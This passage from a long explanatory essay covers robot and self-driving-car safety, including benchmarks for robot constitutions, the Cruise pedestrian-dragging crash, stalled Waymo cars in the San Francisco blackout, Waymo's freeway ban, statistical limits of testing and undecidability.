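They also consider making a robot check its ethical rules with a secure server, and run without the rules if the check fails. A robot that lifts patients would have to do this check while the patient was still in bed, because otherwise a lost connection could change its behaviour in the middle of a lift.

### Robots with written constitutions

Those experiments used a few actions and scores that people had written by hand. As of 2026, many research robots take their plans from large AI models trained on text and images. Designers can give these models rules in ordinary sentences, and a list of such rules is called a robot constitution.

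*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a way to generate constitutions automatically and a test, the ASIMOV benchmark, to measure whether they help. The model receives a description of a situation, sometimes with a picture, and an instruction that a user might give a robot. It then judges, with or without a constitution, whether carrying out the instruction would be desirable, and the researchers compare its verdicts with people's. Agreement was highest, at 84.3 per cent, with a generated constitution, which did better than either no constitution or ones written by people. The model's verdicts still differed from people's in about one case in six.

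*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which is based partly on injury reports from American hospitals. In one of its 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge its severity, and say whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk. ASIMOV-2.0 also includes 287 short videos and 164 images. The images test whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. For example, the model might be told that each arm can carry 10 kg and then have to point to the objects the robot can safely lift.

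| What the model had to do | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury from a written description | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Respect the robot's physical limits | Limits broken in 38.6% of cases by the best model and 75% by the worst |

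The models were much better at recognising danger in general than at judging what a given robot could safely do about it, and the second ability matters more for a patient lift. They also did worse with video than with text. Giving the models more computation before they answered and training them to reason about a robot's limits both improved the results.

These models are more than a year old. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's July 2026 planning model followed safety instructions and detected people better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model halted a humanoid when somebody came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* had described the same ability in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

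Hansen and Xu's model was also off by 0.96 seconds on average when it had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A patient who slips from 80 cm above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds. The robot therefore still needs fast sensors and a simple monitor to catch a slip. The planning model is more useful before the lift, when it can detect that the wheelchair's brakes are off.

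### What the benchmarks leave out

Naming the danger in a written story is different from acting well on a ward. The title of *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test closer to actual conduct. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human to step in when it is uncertain. In November 2026, alongside the newer system presented in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind released a benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a figure of 99.5 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model.

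Asking for help also has drawbacks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends that a robot unsure about a danger look from a better angle, try a small and limited test, or ask. It adds that researchers should judge requests for help together with the response time and the burden on people. If a lift calls the nurse thirty times a night when nothing is wrong, the nurse will probably start to answer more slowly, and the safety case for the lift depends on a prompt answer. The survey also notes that the results of one household safety benchmark hold only for its list of tasks and its simulator or robot.

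Another gap comes from how researchers choose the questions. Jindal and colleagues discarded written scenarios on which their human raters disagreed too much. This makes it possible to mark the answers, but it removes many cases where reasonable people differ, such as a frail patient who insists on walking. Injury reports record burns and broken bones, but they are also unlikely to mention that somebody ignored a refusal. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence that a model recognises physical danger than that it can weigh a person's wishes against their safety.

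### Safe robots or moral robots?

Some philosophers think designers should aim only for robots that recognise danger. In 2018 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins rejected the usual reasons for building "artificial moral agents". They argued that preventing harm is a matter of safety, so engineers should call robots built for that purpose "safe robots". Describing machines as moral also encourages users to believe that a robot may care about them. And a machine can work in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, while a human decides what to do.

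Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, replies that safety and morality overlap only partly. Fossa imagines a robot that has to feed a very weak patient of sound mind without hurting her. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. It injures nobody, yet many people would say that it wrongs her. Fossa also objects that a robot that froze whenever a moral question came up would no longer work autonomously. Freezing would be even worse in a patient lift, because stopping in mid-air can injure someone.

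Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which physical safety always comes first and the robot otherwise respects the user's preferences. A self-driving wheelchair could let an impatient user take the controls, then lock them out if they were about to hit something. Putting safety first suits the wheelchair because the danger is immediate and may threaten other people. But it works badly for Fossa's patient, because the robot would go on feeding her against her wishes.

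Suppose a competent patient refuses to be moved. A lift that stays within its limits but moves her anyway is safe in the engineer's sense, so Fossa is right that safety alone is not enough. But a simple rule fixes this. The lift should not start without the patient's agreement, and if she objects in mid-air, it should take her to the nearest support, since stopping immediately would leave her hanging. The designer has done the moral thinking beforehand, so the robot does not have to weigh moral considerations itself. In Moor's terms, the lift in Fossa's example needs to be a better implicit agent, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept the rule without calling the robot moral.

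A harder case is a patient with dementia who shouts "no" when she has to be moved to relieve a pressure sore. Leaving her may make the sore worse, but moving her overrides a refusal she may be competent to make. An explicit agent could give each consideration a number, but to choose the number for her refusal it would have to judge her competence, and Hutler and colleagues doubt that we want robots to judge a patient's autonomy. A nurse usually has time to decide while the patient is still in bed. Once the robot has lifted her, the rule about the nearest support applies whether or not she is competent.

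Ben Byford, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, makes the best case for going further. A robot with only safety features may do nothing in a situation its designers left out. Suppose a patient's oxygen tube has caught on the bed rail and tightens as the robot returns her to bed. The nearest-support rule would make things worse. A robot with a planning model that recognised the tube could move her the other way, within the verified limits on speed and tilt, and call the nurse. This might prevent an injury that no written rule covered, but the robot might also mistake a loose blanket cord for a tube and keep a patient in the air for no reason. The hospital would need trials with snagged tubes and harmless cords to find out which happens more often.

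## What happened when robotaxis carried out their safe response?

The patient lift is hypothetical, but driverless taxis already carry out safe responses on public roads. In two cases in San Francisco, the response caused part of the harm. In October 2023, a robotaxi that had just hit a pedestrian pulled over to clear the road and dragged her beneath it. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city, and robotaxis stopped in intersections, waiting for a person to confirm that they could go.

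### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was pulling away from a traffic light. A Nissan with a human driver was in the next lane. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

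*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the robotaxi's role in the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. In this timeline, zero is the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the robotaxi's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
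| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and from then on detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
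| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on, with a tyre on her leg |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but the software made errors in interpreting the scene. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had braked the moment she entered its lane, but the software ordered braking half a second later. The software had also failed to predict that she might end up there, which Exponent named as a contributing factor. Exponent doubted that a human driver could have reacted in time, though it accepted that some would have braked or swerved.

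After the impact, the woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. A mapping error also contributed to the car's decision to move. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

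### Why pulling over was the wrong aim

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. In this case, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it ordered the car to pull over.

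That manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, or stable stop, but the car had already stopped. It moved off about a twentieth of a second later to stop in a better place, but the new place was better only for other traffic. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until its software has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car.

If the software cannot establish that, Koopman thinks it should wait briefly for a person to look. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. He suggests that the designers may have been reacting to public criticism of robotaxis that had stalled and blocked traffic.

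A car that moves when it should have stayed still can drag somebody along the road, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a minute or so by wrongly staying put. On a street with a 25 mph limit, a car should therefore need much stronger evidence to move than to stay. The choice would be harder on a freeway, where other vehicles might hit the stationary car at 65 mph.

Two safeguards did work as designed. The car braked for an object it could not identify, because its software presumed that such an object might be a person. Later, the woman's trapped body made a wheel spin, and the software began to stop the car because it was not moving as commanded. Without this simple check of wheel movement, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, because the software, despite its cameras and lidar, never recognised that she was there.

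Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was certainly unusual, but an engineer doesn't have to imagine the Nissan to ask what happens if a car pulls over with someone underneath it. A hazard analysis of the command "pull over" should include that question. The failed assumption was that a person the software had stopped tracking was no longer there.

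On 2 November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years. Cruise also developed an update and stated that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had been running it.

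### What Cruise did not tell regulators

The remote assistants seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's incident team in San Francisco first classified the crash as minor. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. At 3:45 the next morning, the company's crisis team received a message that the car had moved forward with the woman beneath it.

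Later that day Cruise met several public bodies, which did not all learn the same things:

- City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company.
- California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says that Cruise did not disclose the dragging and that it found out from another agency.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, reportedly received the full video, but Cruise did not play all of it at their meeting or discuss the dragging.

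Cruise's written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 11 October also omitted the dragging, and journalists saw a video that ended at impact. By the time of these discussions, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew what had happened. Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure to poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also mentioned internet trouble during the DMV meeting.

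Cruise kept its cars on the road, and its chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare event. The DMV suspended the company's permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Cruise had not disclosed the part of the crash in which the car's protective response did the damage. In Koopman's view, this failure to disclose was arguably the main reason for the shutdown, more than the crash itself. It also mattered for safety, because regulators could not ask whether the rest of the fleet would respond the same way until they knew what the car had done.

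### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Stalled robotaxis had been a nuisance in San Francisco for years before many of them stopped at once during a blackout. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to roughly 30 per cent of the city. The robotaxis belonged to Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

When a traffic light is dark, a Waymo car treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. It sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and may wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars handled these well at first, but by evening they were sending requests faster than the assistants could answer them.

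Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. According to the local news site The Voice of San Francisco, the exact figure was 1,593 and just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. Waymo eventually suspended its service, but waited to do so because its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips.

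The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, summarised the evidence from a public hearing in March 2026. On at least 63 occasions somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two cars themselves. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA does not report what happened to anyone waiting for that help.

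City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency workers 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

### When every car asks for help at once

It is reasonable for a single car to wait at a dark intersection, because the wait is short and other drivers can usually get round it. A simplified calculation shows how quickly this changes in a fleet. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If all of them served the 800 cars in the blackout area and each request took one minute, they could answer about 70 requests a minute.

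If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, it spends one minute in every 21 standing still. At any moment about 800 ÷ 21 ≈ 38 cars are stationary, and the assistants can easily keep up. If so many traffic lights are dark that each car asks for help after only 5 minutes of driving, the assistants can still answer only 70 requests a minute, which keeps 70 × 5 = 350 cars moving. The other 450 are stationary, about twelve times as many as before, and each stop lasts 450 ÷ 70 ≈ 6.4 minutes.

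The real figures were different, and the assistants had other cities to look after. The calculation also ignores the congestion that stationary cars add. Still, it shows why a rule that engineers have tested on one car, or in a small power cut, can fail in a large blackout. If cars stopped for unrelated reasons, a few would be stationary at any time and they would be scattered. But a blackout presents the same problem to every car, and all the cars run the same software and rely on the same group of people.

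Power cuts are foreseeable in any city, and it was also foreseeable that a stalled robotaxi could obstruct a fire engine. Fortune (2025) reports that San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of cases of robotaxis standing still and blocking traffic before the state gave its approval. Waymo had not prepared for so many simultaneous requests. It introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the cars correctly followed the procedure by stopping and requesting confirmation, but the procedure wrongly assumed that somebody would answer quickly.

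A hospital with robotic patient lifts would rely on the same assumption. One nurse could reach one stalled lift within two minutes, but if a network fault stopped ten lifts at once, each with a patient in the air, three nurses could not reach them all in time. The safety case for a single lift would not reveal this problem.

### Waymo's changes after the blackout

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut. Wang reports that cars receiving the alert can cross dark intersections without contacting an assistant. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote assistants it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

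The fleet message addresses the main cause because it reduces the number of requests. It also removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. That is probably worthwhile, given how many dark signals the cars handled and how much trouble the waiting caused, but Waymo would need to watch for collisions at intersections with dark signals. The message also has to reach the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake. A car that has lost contact therefore needs a response it can complete alone, such as clearing the intersection and parking.

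California has since allowed emergency officials to send a company an electronic request for its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This could have helped during the blackout, when a Waymo car encroached on a scene where firefighters were working and one of them had to deal with it. But a car waiting in a queue for remote help cannot leave within two minutes unless it can move without that help.

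### The freeway restriction of November 2026

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Where the priorities were wrong, the cars entered the roadworks while manoeuvring to avoid another hazard.

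Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 cars. The updated software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car down when it might be inside a closure. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The incidents included three cars entering an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

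On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" in construction zones where people and equipment are present. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo already knew about this hazard, having recalled its cars for it five months earlier. The assumption that the summer's software update had fixed it was wrong. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, but a car in a closed lane has no obviously safe response. It may block construction vehicles if it stops or drive towards workers if it continues. Keeping the car out of closed lanes is much safer than relying on it to get out again. Until the software can reliably keep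 it out, a ban does so by restricting where it may go.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As in the Cruise crash, the car needed to account for a person its sensors could not detect. Waymo had finished updating the software for the intersection problem on 6 November.

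The freeway problem still had no such remedy on 30 November, when Rivers reported that Waymo was keeping its driverless cars off freeways. The cars still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo is testing them on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. The department has set no date for a decision.

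## Why can't every dangerous situation be foreseen?

Better engineering could not have given designers a complete list of what can go wrong, although it might have stopped Cruise's car from dragging a pedestrian and kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. Designers cannot write down everything they want a robot to do, and their tests are too short to reveal very rare failures. No general method can prove that an arbitrary program is safe, and parts that each work correctly can still combine badly. The limit on proving programs safe rests on a mathematical theorem, but it probably matters least of the four in practice.

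### What designers mean and what they write down

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. "Move the patient to the chair without hurting them" is a clear instruction to a nurse. A specification for a patient lift turns that instruction into weights, heights and force limits, and may not mention a hearing aid caught in the sling or a visitor sitting in the wheelchair. A nurse can deal with these problems by understanding the purpose of the instruction.

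Burton and colleagues trace the gap to the setting, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A city street contains many kinds of people and vehicles, and it keeps changing, partly because people alter their behaviour around automated cars. A human driver interprets odd situations without written instructions, but the specification for a driverless car has to cover them, including those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

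Engineers who cannot write down the right behaviour as rules can use machine learning and supply examples instead. They then have to show that the software has learned that behaviour, which is no easier. Burton and colleagues point out that a learned detector might give an 83 per cent probability that an object is a pedestrian, then 26 per cent in the next, almost identical video frame, where it rates a road sign as more likely.

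The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 addresses part of the problem. Engineers following it search for "triggering conditions", circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, and then change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates. They must also argue that few unknown conditions remain. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard does not specify how many are acceptable, and that some will inevitably remain in a complex system. Poor lighting is an obvious problem for a camera, but combinations of conditions are much harder to predict, such as low sun on a wet road while a cyclist carries a mirror.

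How much this matters depends on the setting. Carmakers reduce the number of unforeseen situations by limiting a system to mapped districts or to stretches of highway in good weather. Burton and colleagues note that these restrictions make the system less useful. The restrictions also work only if the robot can detect when it is leaving its permitted setting, which Waymo's cars failed to do at the closed lanes.

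### How much testing would be enough

Testing can reveal problems that nobody thought to specify, provided that they happen often enough. Suppose that a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be confident to a level *C* that the true rate is below *p*, testers need a distance so long that a car with rate *p* would have only a 1 − C chance of completing it without a fatal crash:

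(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The approximation is very close when *p* is small. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test must cover about three times the average distance between failures at the rate the testers want to rule out.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Based on the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. Since a real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, the report also calculates how far it would have to drive to measure its failure rate, or to show that it was better than human drivers.

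| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures assume 95 per cent confidence. With those in the last row, a car that is in fact 20 per cent better also has an 80 per cent chance of passing. Testing can therefore answer questions about injuries long before questions about deaths.

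### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. That does not show that its cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation requires a test with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The calculation's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also an average for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

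The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police, but the reduction is also large for serious crashes, where it made no such adjustment.

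An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The difference in total crashes varied between cities, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars are on average considerably safer than human drivers.

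An average can still hide a rare hazard. A failure that happens once in a billion miles would have had about a 76 per cent chance of not appearing in Waymo's record. If the fleet drove four million miles a week, such a failure would appear about once every five years. The record also counts only crashes in which something touches a Waymo car, so it leaves out incidents such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, as one did during the San Francisco blackout.

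Software updates also make safety harder to measure. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few miles for each. That is reasonable for judging the service so far, but miles driven with old software are evidence about a new version only if the update has not made anything worse. If a version covered 24 million miles without a death during six weeks of use, those miles alone would, by the formula above, rule out only death rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate.

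New places raise the same problem. The cities in Waymo's data get little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' reliance on roads mapped in advance. Waymo left freeways out of the comparison because it had driven too few miles on them, so nobody could have used the comparison to foresee the trouble with closed freeway lanes.

Besides using mileage as evidence of safety, Waymo prepares a safety case before releasing software, and it has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide useful evidence about fatal crashes without anyone having to wait for new ones. But the reconstructed crashes all come from human driving, so they cannot include any that only a driverless car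 would cause.

### Software that must almost never fail

Some systems have to meet much stricter targets than cars do. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

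Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six bugs reduced the chance of failure on each input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

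The other shortcut is to run several separately written versions of the software and let them vote. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already shown that such versions can fail together more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli add that no practical test could rule this out for very reliable software. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together a thousand times as often, once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

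These results concern extreme targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) similarly concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" reliability levels, but a modest level is sometimes enough. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

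The patient lift's emergency lowering system could be such a case. If the system must fail no more than once in 10,000 uses, the formula requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. At two minutes per test, one machine could finish them in 42 days. The result would apply only to patients and faults like those in the tests, but the hospital would have a measured figure for the reliability of a function that lives depend on.

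### What Rice's theorem rules out

Tests cover only a sample of the situations a robot could face. A proof can cover all of them, but no program can determine, for every robot's software, whether the robot will always behave acceptably.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) explains that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

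*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which we can adapt to a robot:

1. Suppose that a checker could tell, for any robot program, whether it will ever open the gripper.
2. Take any other program, B, and write a robot program that first runs B with its outputs disconnected from the motors. The robot program opens the gripper if B finishes, and otherwise never does.
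3. The checker's verdict on the robot program would then reveal whether B finishes.
4. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every B, so the checker cannot exist.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses the halting problem to construct a moral choice that a robot cannot always get right. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. A robot must release the engineer if the software is sound, and keep the engineer in custody if it could ever send a train towards workers on the track. The source code fully determines the right answer, yet any program controlling the robot will, for some switch software, either choose wrongly or never reach a decision. This holds even if the switch software always finishes quickly, because only one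 of infinitely many inputs might trigger the dangerous instruction.

Englert and colleagues accept that such cases may be rare and contrived. Designers can also avoid the problem by using only software that they know how to verify, since the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. The programming language Rocq, for example, accepts only programs written in a form that guarantees they will finish. Rice's theorem allows a checker that may answer "not proved", though such a checker will reject some harmless programs. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a specification and a proof that the software meets it, in a form that a computer can check. The regulator then only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

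Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties and making every run stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already performs a fixed amount of computation, so in principle engineers could test it on every possible input. In practice, there are too many inputs to test. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

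Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable one, much as runtime assurance does. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining "acceptable", which brings back the semantic gap. Forcing a program to end also doesn't make it safe for a patient lift to stop in mid-air.

Undecidability therefore rules out a universal checker but only weakly constrains a careful designer. Englert and colleagues worry that governments will cite it to excuse a weapon's mistakes as provably unavoidable. That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem does not force anyone to deploy software they cannot verify.

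### Accidents without a broken design

Parts that have been verified individually can still cause harm in combination. Burton and McDermid call a failure "systemic" if it arises from interactions among a system's parts or between the system and its surroundings. For example, a driver and an automated system may take conflicting actions because they have different pictures of the road.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such accidents in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. One of his main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency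 supply. The stuck valve and the misleading lamp were ordinary faults, but together they hid what was happening to the reactor.

Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that have both "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling". Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to step in. He called the accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can add interactions of their own. The robotaxis in the blackout fit this description well, since each car's cautious request for help delayed the answers to the others.

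In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow predicted, including air traffic control, electricity supply and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a crowded, moving deck, and many of the sailors are young and stay only briefly. The researchers attributed the low accident rate to constant training, several people watching each critical step, and a willingness to report mistakes. In an emergency, whoever has the relevant knowledge takes charge, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

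This answer shows that organisations can make dangerous work much safer, but it does not refute Perrow. He gave no rate at which normal accidents should occur, so a long safe period is compatible with his theory. This is also a weakness, because it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents in a safety record that had seemed excellent, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

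Robot owners may not have the staff to copy the way an aircraft carrier stays safe. A carrier depends on large numbers of trained people who practise together every day, while a hospital may buy patient lifts partly because it is short of staff. The hospital may do better to make its system of lifts less complex and less tightly coupled. For instance, if each lift can lower its patient without the ward's network, a network fault cannot leave ten patients stuck in the air.

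### People as the last defence

Designers often rely on a person to take over when a machine meets something unexpected. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. A designer who considers people unreliable automates whatever is easy to automate and leaves the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch for failures and deal with the hardest situations, but gets little practice at controlling the machine.

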